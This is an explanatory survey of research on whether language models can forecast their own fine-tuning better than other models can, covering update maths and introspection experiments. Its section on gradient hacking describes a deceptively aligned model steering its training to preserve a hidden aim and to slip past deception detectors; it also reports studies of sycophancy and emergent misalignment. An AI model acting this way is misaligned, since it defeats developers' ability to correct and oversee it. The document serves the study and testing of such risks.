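# Comparing a model's forecasts of its own fine-tuning with other models' forecasts

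## What it means for a model to forecast its own training

In self-forecasting of training, a language model reads about a round of training that developers could apply to it and predicts how the training would change it. The prediction may be about a small change, such as whether one extra example would make a certain sentence more probable, or a large one, such as whether a whole dataset would make the model deceptive. Researchers can then run the training and compare the result with the prediction.

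When a model correctly predicts the result of its own fine-tuning, it may be using information about itself that nobody else has, or only general knowledge of how fine-tuning usually turns out. The standard way to separate these explanations is to have other models forecast the same change. The *target model* is the model being trained, and the *forecaster* is the model, person or statistical method that makes the prediction. A *training update* is the change that training makes to the target's weights, and so to its behaviour. In a *self-forecast*, the target predicts its own update, and in a *cross-forecast*, a different model predicts that update from the same information. The *self-advantage* is how much better models predict their own updates than each other's, after allowing for differences in forecasting skill and in how hard each target is to forecast.

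### What a training step does

A language model is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its *weights* are the numbers that determine the function. There are often billions of them, and in most models they stay the same while the model answers a question. A *forward pass* is the computation from text to probabilities. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers in that computation, so they differ from one text to the next.

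Training changes a model's weights using a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a single correct token, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.3 gives a loss of 1.20 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The *gradient* of the loss, written ∇L, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model further, after its main training, on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as the most fundamental form of fine-tuning because the gradients of many more complicated methods show that they are variations of it.

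Write all the weights as one long vector θ. One step of gradient descent then gives the new weights:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The minus sign makes the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss.

Now let f be any quantity that one can measure on the model and that varies smoothly with the weights. It could be the log-probability of a sentence that is not in the training data. It could also be a score that the model gives to someone else's answer: *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) works out how one gradient update changes the reward that a model assigns to an answer it has not trained on. For a small step, f changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights, and putting in the update equation gives

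Δf ≈ −η ∇f · ∇L

The dot stands for the inner product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. For example, a toy model with three weights might have ∇f = (2, −1, 0) and ∇L = (−1, 1, 5). The inner product is −2 − 1 + 0 = −3. With η = 0.01, the formula gives Δf = −0.01 × (−3) = +0.03. If f is the log-probability of a sentence, the sentence becomes about 3% more probable. An inner product of +3 would have made it about 3% less probable. The third weight moves furthest but contributes nothing, because f does not depend on it.

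The formula is an approximation. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) derives it for log-probabilities and shows that the error grows with the square of the step size, so halving the learning rate cuts the error to about a quarter. The paper also proves that, to first order, training on example A changes the log-probability of example B as much as training on B would change that of A. Many practical optimizers rescale the gradient before applying it. The actual weight change then replaces −η∇L, and the rest of the reasoning still holds.

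*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a version of the formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how much training on one prompt changes a model's output on another. It splits the effect into three factors. The first measures how far the model's current answer on the training example is from the wanted answer. The second, the *empirical neural tangent kernel*, compares how the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on its weights. If both outputs depend on the same weights in the same way, training on the first prompt changes the output on the second a lot. The third only converts the result into log-probabilities. An outsider could often guess the effect without the formula, since training on French recipes will presumably make other French recipes more probable, but the kernel comes from the weights of the model being trained.

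### What a forward pass leaves out

Both gradients in the formula depend on the target's weights. Two models given the same training example can have different values of ∇L and ∇f, so a training step on it may raise f in one model and lower it in the other. A forecaster that could compute both gradients for the target could mostly calculate the change in f instead of forecasting it.

A model writing a forecast runs only forward passes, which produce activations but no gradient. Computing the gradient also requires backpropagation, which works back through the layers from the loss. The target model is still in an unusual position because, when it reads the training example in its prompt, it processes the example with the same weights that the training step would change. For a typical layer, the gradient combines the activations entering the layer with an error signal from the loss. The forward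 pass supplies only the activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can use this partial information.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) discusses newer architectures that update a set of "fast weights" as they read. At every token, the update amounts to a gradient step on a linear layer. These steps help the model remember the text it is reading, but they do not give it the gradient of a proposed fine-tuning loss over all its weights.

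### From one example to a whole run

At the finest level, a forecaster predicts how training on a single example changes a single measurement, such as a log-probability or the output of a *probe*. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property of the text from the model's activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell from activations whether a sentence was positive or negative, with an average accuracy of 73.1%. A training step changes the model's weights and leaves the probe unchanged, but the probe's output shifts because the new weights produce different activations for the same sentence. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) makes the same point about activations in general, that training changes them only through the weights.

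A full fine-tuning run consists of many such steps, and the first-order changes add up:

Δf ≈ −Σ η ∇f(θₜ) · ∇L(θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t, and θₜ stands for the weights just before step t. Every term after the first depends on weights that do not exist yet when the forecaster answers. Even perfect knowledge of the target's present weights would directly settle only the first term, and the forecaster would have to work through the rest or estimate it. One shortcut is to treat the run as a single large displacement. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) does this with a first-order expansion, to compare the step that one example would cause with the whole distance between a model and its fine-tuned version. The approximation gets worse as that distance grows.

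A forecaster can also predict the course of a training run rather than a single measurement. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters the first fifth of each run's loss or reward curve, along with the run's settings, a description and excerpts of its code, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. The curve summarizes how well training is going but gives little information about what the trained model will be like to interact with.

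The coarsest forecasts are about a model's behaviour after training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 target models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one failure more frequent. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer, and describe this as a proxy for open-ended behaviour. They also had target models forecast their own behaviour, because a model "may have privileged knowledge of how its own weights would update".

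### Gradient hacking and the case for easier tests

Much of the interest in such knowledge comes from a worry about *gradient hacking*, in which a model acts so that training changes it in a direction it prefers. In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) described this danger in a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves as its trainers wish while pursuing an aim of its own. Such a model might check whether its aim is intact and fail badly at its task if not. Gradient descent follows only the effects of small changes to the current weights, and any small change to the aim would raise the loss, so training would preserve the aim. Hubinger was particularly concerned about developers whose tools for detecting deceptive reasoning are too resource-intensive to run more than once, at the end of training. By then the model might have steered its training so that it still behaves deceptively but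 no longer does the reasoning that the tools could detect.

Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, doubts that Hubinger's mechanism works as described, partly because neural networks' loss surfaces have so many dimensions that they rarely contain the local traps it relies on. Forecasting is central to Ngo's own definition, in which a gradient hacker has knowledge about possible courses of its training that the training algorithm does not use, and acts on that knowledge to influence which course training takes.

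There is no convincing evidence that any model has hacked its own gradients. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues that this would be hard during supervised fine-tuning, based on a comparison with tamper resistance, the attempt to build models whose safety properties survive later fine-tuning. Developers who work on tamper resistance can optimize the weights directly, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning undo the result of one leading method. A model has fewer means than those developers because it can act only through its outputs and internal representations. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only one kind of training, and better tamper-resistance methods would weaken it. By contrast, *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) speculates that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, hacked its own gradients in a benign direction. This is an untested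 interpretation of the model's unusual character.

Because a direct test of gradient hacking is hard to design, alignment researchers have proposed measuring easier tasks first. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) notes that a model may lack access to its own weights, and suggests testing components of the skill, for instance by giving a model some weights and telling it to edit them so that later training has a stated result. Another proposal is a set of supervised tasks about a model's internals, which developers would give to the model throughout its training and also to smaller models. One task is to predict whether training the model on a datapoint will improve a linear probe for a particular concept at a particular layer. If f is the probe's score, the model must predict the sign of −∇f · ∇L. Researchers can find the right answer by taking the training step on a copy of the model and testing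 the probe again.

The battery is based on the idea that gradient hacking is probably strictly harder than these tasks, so a model should become good at some of them before it can hack its gradients. That would also answer the worry that a gradient hacker could hack the tests, because high scores on the easier tests should have revealed the risk earlier. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which calls the capability requirements for gradient hacking "understudied", also proposes tests of precursor abilities. However, the order of difficulty is a judgement that no experiment has established, and a model might conceivably steer its training using only general knowledge. A high score would also need interpreting.

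### The confound

Suppose a developer asks a model what would happen if it were trained on code full of security holes. The model predicts that it would start giving harmful advice on other subjects, and it may well be right. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning only on insecure code, gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Any model whose training data includes this research can make the same forecast from memory, whether or not it is the model being fine-tuned.

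The difficulty remains even when the test covers only cases where models differ. The effect of insecure code does vary between models, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that found no effect in Qwen3-32B. But the paper also found that a model's size and initial level of alignment predict how susceptible it is, and that models that started out better aligned got worse by more (correlation −0.60). The correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, but that hardly matters to a forecaster. A model that predicts an unusual outcome for itself may be reasoning from its size and its record of good behaviour, both of which an outsider can look up.

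*General knowledge of fine-tuning* is what any well-informed forecaster can infer about an update from the data, the training recipe and the way other models responded. This knowledge can be considerable, and some models have more of it than others. Zhao and colleagues showed nine models two training curves and the two anonymized groups of settings behind them, and asked which settings had produced which curve. The five strongest models were right over 80% of the time, and three did no better than chance. The task did not require access to the weights from those runs. A strong model may therefore forecast its own fine-tuning well only because it is good at forecasting fine-tuning in general.

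*Privileged access* is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer with the same prompt and data cannot. The term comes from the philosophy of mind, and Aoki and colleagues illustrate it with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or what you tell them. Their strict definition for language models requires that the model can reliably recover a quantity because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot. For training updates, the observer should also see the fine-tuning data and recipe. Otherwise, the model could forecast better just because it had more information about the training.

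*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access in this sense from second-order computation, in which a model works on a representation of its own processing. A model can have privileged access without second-order computation, because it can produce an answer that depends on its own weights just by running on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

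The definition suggests a test, which *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) states as a requirement: a model with privileged access should report on its own state better than another model can from the same external information. For training, this means comparing self-forecasts with cross-forecasts of the same update. Binder and colleagues had already made such a comparison in *Looking Inward* (2024) for a simpler case, a model's ordinary answers to prompts.

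## The original cross-prediction experiment

*Looking Inward*, by Binder and colleagues, tested whether language models can introspect, using only the models' answers. It appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in revised form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In its main experiment, models predicted how they and other models would answer ordinary prompts. They did not have to forecast a training update, but researchers have adopted the design to compare models' forecasts of their own fine-tuning with other models' forecasts of it.

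### A definition that needs a second model

The paper defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow, by logic or induction, from one's training data. To make this measurable, the researchers use a two-part criterion. Take a model, M1, and some fact, F. M1 counts as knowing F through introspection when

1. it answers a question about F correctly, and
2. a second and stronger model, M2, fails to give F in answer to the same question, even with M1's training data to draw on.

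The second condition excludes many true statements that a model can make. M1 can correctly output 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4, but so can many other models. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is a fact about one model, but GPT-4o probably got it from its fine-tuning data or its prompt, and M2 could get it from the same source.

No outside researcher can give M2 the whole training data of a model like GPT-4o. Binder and colleagues instead gave M2 thousands of examples of M1's behaviour, and assumed these were roughly as useful for the task as the training data. In a footnote to the published version, they add that a failure by M2 is informative but does not prove that F cannot be derived from the data. M2 might miss a pattern that a better forecaster would find. It is easier to give both models equal information when they forecast fine-tuning, because researchers can show them the same dataset and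 recipe.

Binder and colleagues cite an earlier, similar experiment by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022, which gave some evidence that a model judges its own knowledge more accurately than a second model does after fine-tuning on the same data. *Looking Inward* turned this comparison between two models into a general test for privileged access.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers first recorded how a model behaves. For example, they asked for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and the model answered "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked the model to suppose that it had received this prompt and to give the second character of its response. The correct answer was "o". The model could not look this up, because the second conversation did not include its earlier reply.

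They asked for a property of the answer because a model could give the whole answer without predicting anything, by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and responding to the prompt inside the question. Naming the answer's second character takes an extra step, and the models had to do this without *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. A model that could first write "Togo" would only have to read off the letter.

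Other questions were about the first word of the answer, whether a number would be even or odd, whether the answer would be among certain options, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two actions. The researchers used six of the twelve datasets for training, including sequences of countries and unfinished Wikipedia sentences, and kept the other six for testing, including sequences of animals and multiple-choice exam questions. The kinds of property were the same in both halves, so a model that had learned to give the second character of a country's name would later have to do the same for an animal's.

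The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 70B from Meta, all released by 2024. Before fine-tuning, they did poorly at the task. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, Llama 70B 26.4% and GPT-3.5 16.3%, which is about as good as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct answers about its own behaviour, using a single pass through the data to limit memorization. Accuracy on the held-out datasets rose to 49.4% for GPT-4o, 48.5% for Llama 70B and 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

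A rise of this size does not show introspection, since the training data contained much information about each model's habits. To control for that, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of questions, with answers taken from the first model's behaviour. Fine-tuning slightly changes how a model behaves, and both models had to predict the first model's behaviour after its fine-tuning. This should have slightly favoured the second model, which had trained on exactly that behaviour, while the first had trained on its own behaviour from before fine-tuning.

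The researchers compared every score with a baseline, the accuracy you would get by always giving the target's most common answer to that type of question. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always says "even" will be right 80% of the time without looking at the prompts. They computed this baseline separately for each model, task and property. They left out prompts the target had refused to answer, and counted a refusal to predict as a wrong prediction.

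### Each model predicted itself better

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, although generally more capable, predicted Llama's behaviour with only 31.8% accuracy. This gap of 16.7 percentage points could have had a mundane cause, such as fine-tuning settings that suited Llama better than GPT-4o, so the researchers also tested the reverse. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6%.

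A general difference in skill cannot produce both results. If GPT-4o were worse at this kind of question, it would have predicted both targets less accurately than Llama did. One target also cannot have been much easier than the other for both models, because each model predicted itself well and the other poorly. The definition requires M2 to be the stronger model, which is true only when GPT-4o predicts Llama, but that comparison would be difficult to interpret without the reverse one.

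GPT-3.5's predictions of its own behavior were only 0.8 percentage points more accurate than other models' predictions. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but far too small to support a claim of special access. On new prompts from the datasets used in training, GPT-3.5 had no advantage. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to work out an answer and then a property of that answer in a single pass. If so, the size of a model's advantage in predicting itself depends partly on how demanding the question is, even when the model has the relevant information.

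The researchers also tested whether the outsiders needed more examples by training GPT-4o on different amounts of data about Llama. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 35.2% with 10,000, and using 30,000 did not improve it further. The paper does not explain why this plateau is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but both figures are at least 13 points below Llama's accuracy. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 itself.

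The wording may also have handicapped forecasters predicting a different model, because the questions still asked what "you" would answer. In one test, the researchers changed the training prompts to say "another model" when GPT-4o was predicting GPT-4. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still below the 48.6% GPT-4 achieved when predicting itself.

An appendix to the published version compares every model's predictions with every model's behaviour. It shows that GPT-4o and Llama, each trained on tens of thousands of examples of the other's answers, still made predictions that matched their own behaviour more often than the other's. GPT-4o's predictions matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time and its own 42% of the time. Llama's predictions matched GPT-4o's behaviour 37% of the time and its own 45% of the time.

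This is good evidence that the models could reach their own answers without data about themselves. It also makes the outsiders' scores harder to interpret. A forecaster that keeps falling back on its own answers is probably not learning all it could from the examples, so better training might remove part of the gap. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) makes a related criticism, describing its own baseline, which is taken from the behaviour of other models, as a stronger control than an imitator trained on finite fine-tuning data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes an objection from Song and colleagues, who attribute the whole effect to similarity, since no model resembles the target more than the target itself.

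### Predicting probabilities as well as answers

The training data contained only each model's most likely answer, so it didn't show whether the model would give that answer nearly always or only slightly more often than another. Binder and colleagues therefore also tested whether a model could predict how often it would give each answer. A model that can do this must be using something that the training examples did not contain.

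Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it were perfectly *calibrated*, it would say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% when asked what the second character of its answer would be. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the researchers sampled 20 responses to the prompt itself and 20 to the hypothetical question about it. They measured the average gap between the actual and predicted probabilities in percentage points, so a lower number means better calibration.

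For the second character of animal names, Llama 70B's gap was 23.0 points before training, 8.7 after self-prediction training, and 21.3 after training to predict another model (cross-prediction training). GPT-4o showed the same pattern on all four properties the researchers examined. The two kinds of training differed most on questions about ethical stance, such as whether the model would pick the more short-sighted option, where the gap was 6.9 points after self-prediction training and 42.4 after cross-prediction training.

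Llama's results were more mixed. It did well on first words and second characters, but for ethical stance its gap was 25.3 points after self-prediction training, compared with 19.5 for cross-prediction. For predicting whether its answer would be among certain options, self-prediction training improved Llama's calibration only from 14.0 to 12.9. The calibration result therefore supports the main experiment strongly for GPT-4o but only for some properties in Llama.

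### Predictions after a change in behaviour

The second main experiment is closer to fine-tuning forecasts because it involves a training update. It starts from GPT-4o after self-prediction training, again called M1, and has four steps.

1. The researchers collected 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that behaves differently from GPT-4o.
2. They fine-tuned M1 on these responses, which produced a changed model, M_C. The data contained only prompts and answers, with no hypothetical questions about what a model would do.
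3. They gave M_C new prompts and selected those on which its behaviour now differed from M1's.
4. They asked M_C hypothetical questions about these prompts, and compared its predictions with both the old and the new behaviour.

M_C's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and M1's old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers chose Claude's responses over random text so that the new behaviour would stay sensible and about as complex as the old.

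The averages combine different kinds of question. On ethical stance, 76.0% of the predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% the old. This question has only two possible answers, and the test used only prompts on which the answer had changed, so the two figures add up to 100% and random guessing would score 50% on each. For the third character of a response, where many answers are possible, the figures were 24.9% and 18.3%.

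Fine-tuning can also make a model repeat the same few answers, which would make its new behaviour easier to predict. When the researchers rebalanced the test prompts to remove this difference, M_C's predictions still matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (36.3% against 21.3%). The result was similar for GPT-4 (33.6% against 12.2%), and the difference was smaller for Llama 70B (30.4% against 19.5%). When Llama predicted whether its answer would be among certain options, its predictions matched its old behaviour in 69.6% of cases.

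M_C answers the questions after the update, using the new weights θ′, which already reflect the training, so it is not predicting the effect of its own fine-tuning. To make that prediction, M1 would have had to answer with the old weights θ and work out what the update to θ′ would do. A test of forecasting would show M1 the 1,000 Claude responses before training and ask how training on them would change its answers to the held-out prompts. Binder and colleagues did not do this, and success at their task is little evidence of whether M1 would have succeeded at this harder one.

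The experiment also lacks the control that made the first one persuasive, because no second model was trained on the same Claude responses and then asked to predict M_C. The researchers argue that another model would be unlikely to change in the same way on unseen prompts, so M_C's success is indirect evidence of introspection. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They could have taken a second model that had already learned to predict M1, fine-tuned it on the same 1,000 responses, and asked it about M_C. If its predictions had also moved towards the new behaviour, the Claude data would explain at least part of the result without any special access.

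A simpler explanation for how M_C's predictions could change along with its behaviour is that the same weights produce both. Fine-tuning that makes the model more likely to name a certain animal may therefore also affect its answer to a question about that animal's second letter. In a discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a LessWrong post about the work, one commenter grants that such tracking "could just be a form of consistency", but adds that the statements can still be informative about the model, for instance about whether it has a wealth-seeking policy. That may be enough for someone who wants to know how a model behaves now.

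Models began to lose their ability to predict themselves when they were fine-tuned on more than 1,000 Claude responses. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce this loss, but the researchers left them out to keep the procedure simple. Longer fine-tuning can therefore damage the ability an experiment is meant to measure, which is a reason to collect forecasts before the target's training begins.

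### Where the models failed

The self-advantage appeared mostly on questions that depend on the beginning of a short answer. After self-prediction training, GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Binder and colleagues suggest that later words are harder because the model has to simulate more of its response within one forward pass.

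Models were even worse at predicting long outputs. In earlier experiments, the researchers had asked models to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the number of words in an explanation, and whether a film review would be positive or negative. Most models did no better than the most-common-answer baseline. The researchers left these properties out of the main comparison because questions that no model can answer can't reveal an advantage for any of them. This is sensible for a first test, but it means that the headline accuracies cover only fairly tractable questions. In all of these cases, running the model on the prompt would also be a more reliable way to learn the answer.

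Self-prediction training did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, GPT-4o scored 0.48 after this training and 0.49 after training on similar tasks that did not require introspection. Self-prediction training helped only on a subtask about predicting one's own tokens, where GPT-4o scored 0.41 rather than 0.26, but that subtask closely resembles the training questions.

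Training also did not make GPT-4o noticeably better at telling whether its answers were correct, whether a user's stated opinion had influenced them, or whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?". Researchers had reason to worry that self-knowledge would help copies of a model coordinate without communicating, but the trained model still scored low on a test of that ability.

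Giving way to a user's opinion or doubts is a form of sycophancy, one of the failures that Chen and colleagues later asked models to forecast for their own fine-tuning. It is closer to what developers care about than the second letter of an animal's name is. Binder and colleagues compared only differently trained versions of GPT-4o on these questions, so the result does not show whether an outside model would have done any better.

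## Later tests and stricter controls

Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways, so similarity alone could explain some of each model's advantage in predicting itself. From 2025 on, other researchers repeated the comparison with models more closely related to the target and with other kinds of questions. They also added controls to test whether an answer is about the model at all. Some found a self-advantage and others did not.

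### Near-twins of the target

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without fine-tuning any of them. They chose grammar because a researcher can measure what a model knows about it without asking. Given a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂ that differ in one feature, the model's direct preference is

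ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model in words which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and computed a second preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its answers. If model A has privileged access to its own grammar, its ΔMeta should correlate more strongly with its own ΔDirect than with another model's.

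Similarity between models would produce the same pattern. Suppose A's ΔMeta has a correlation of 0.5 with its own ΔDirect and 0.3 with the ΔDirect of an unrelated model B. Testing a model C that has almost the same grammatical preferences as A can show whether this difference reflects privileged access or similarity. If A's ΔMeta also has a correlation of 0.5 with C's ΔDirect, A's answers contain nothing about A that isn't equally true of C.

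Song and colleagues therefore included pairs of models that differed only in the random weights they started training from. They also included pairs consisting of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, pairs from the same family, and unrelated pairs. They used the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores as a second measure of similarity. They then used a regression to estimate whether being the same model added anything after accounting for similarity.

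The first experiment gave no evidence that models have privileged access to their own grammatical preferences. On the 294 sentence pairs that caused some disagreement among the models, stated and direct preferences agreed significantly more within one model than between unrelated models, but not significantly more than between related models. The models understood the questions, since all of them judged grammar better than chance. But even within one model, stated and direct preferences agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave no evidence of privileged access either.

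This shows that an unrelated model is a weak control and that a sibling model (one that shares the target's architecture, initial weights or most of its training) is a much better one. It does not refute Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before fine-tuning.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and found a self-advantage, meaning that a model forecast its own behaviour better than another model did. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". A forecaster had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. After training on examples of Qwen's behaviour, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen was exactly right 8.9% of the time.

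Another task used activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations on one text with those from another. They might run Qwen on "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and ask Qwen or Llama to predict what Qwen will now output. Qwen predicted its own output with 64.0% accuracy, and Llama predicted it with 54.1%.

The third task included sibling models, and they did as well as the target. The forecaster received a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. A judge model scored the descriptions out of 100:

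| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target | 76.2 |
| Its instruction-tuned version | 77.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |

When the forecasters had to describe whole activations, the target scored 49.7, Llama-3-8B 49.3 and Qwen 21.1. Li and colleagues suggest that forecasters do well when their activations resemble the target's. The advantage on this task is therefore mostly shared across the target's model family. A model other than the target is also at a disadvantage because it must first learn to interpret another network's vectors.

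The hint task involves only text, so its gap of 25 percentage points is better evidence of privileged access. However, the only outsider on that task was an unrelated model, so similarity could still explain part of the gap.

### Guessing the sampling temperature

A model's *sampling temperature* controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection if the temperature caused it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* objects that, by this standard, a patient who reads a thermometer would be introspecting on their fever. It proposes that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

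The researchers first showed that the wording of a request easily misleads models about their sampling temperature. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or crazy sentence at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual one.

They then compared three conditions, using only sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures:

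- **Self-reflection:** a model writes a sentence and then judges its own temperature.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model judges the sentence when it appears in a new prompt as the work of an unnamed model.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model judges the sentence from that same prompt.

In self-reflection, the model has just written the sentence and also has the weights that produced it. The within-model condition separates these two advantages. Neither helped, as self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and accuracy was no better than chance.

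That last fact weakens the result, because the task may have been too hard for any advantage to show. Temperature is also an odd thing to ask about, because the software applies it after the forward pass has produced the probabilities. A model could detect it only indirectly, for example from having just written words to which it assigns low probability.

### Explanations and edited prompts

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps someone else predict its other answers. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two features, such as age. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement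 that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it adds 10 of the 30 available points, so NSG is 0.33. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations scored between 0.11 and 0.37.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five families, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5 models (35.9% against 31.7%) and by 1.7 for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%). Models that reason before answering could have drawn on their private reasoning text, but the Gemma models do not reason this way and still had a small advantage.

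The outside models in this test were at an unusual disadvantage because they had never studied the target. Each had explained its own answer, which happened to match the target's. The result shows that self-explanations contain something specific to the model or its family, but it does not rule out that an outside model with a record of the target's behaviour could supply the same thing.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, did train the outside models. They built a pipeline in which an AI investigator searches a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function with parameters called max and min in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. Each experiment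 yields a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if by at most 15.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on 23,944 questions about their own behaviour, and separate copies were trained on the same number of questions about the other model. All four were then tested on more than a thousand new questions per target model. For both targets, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own, so there was no sign that either model had privileged access to its own behaviour.

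All four also matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts but had no training on either target. This suggests that a capable reader could get most of the useful information from the transcript. If so, privileged access could have improved the forecasts only a little.

### Predicting how often a model misbehaves

*Strangers to Themselves* has the most extensive controls of these studies. Its forecasts concern how often a model does something across many situations, rather than its answer to one prompt. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam knowledge, sycophancy, lying under pressure and several kinds of misuse and rule-breaking. Each evaluation has multiple *conditions*, each with its own rate. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when a user insists on another.

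A forecaster predicts the rate of the behaviour in every condition. Its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so to score well it must predict higher rates in the conditions where the behaviour is more common. A forecaster that gives the same rate everywhere scores zero. The twelve models have only nine different sets of weights, because three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) are each counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. The other six are small or medium models. The researchers chose their prompts and fixed their main claims on one part of the data, then scored the forecasts on another.

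#### The noise ceiling

Measured rates are only estimates. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30% and researchers try 20 questions, the measured rate will often be 20% or 40%. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would therefore have a correlation below 1 with the measured rates. The *noise ceiling*, c, is the correlation a perfect forecaster could expect.

To estimate the ceiling, the researchers simulated pairs of repeated measurements and calculated how well the two agreed. This agreement is the *reliability*, and the ceiling is its square root. For example, a reliability of 0.81 gives a ceiling of 0.9. The ceiling is higher than the reliability because both measurements in a pair contain noise, while a perfect forecast contains none.

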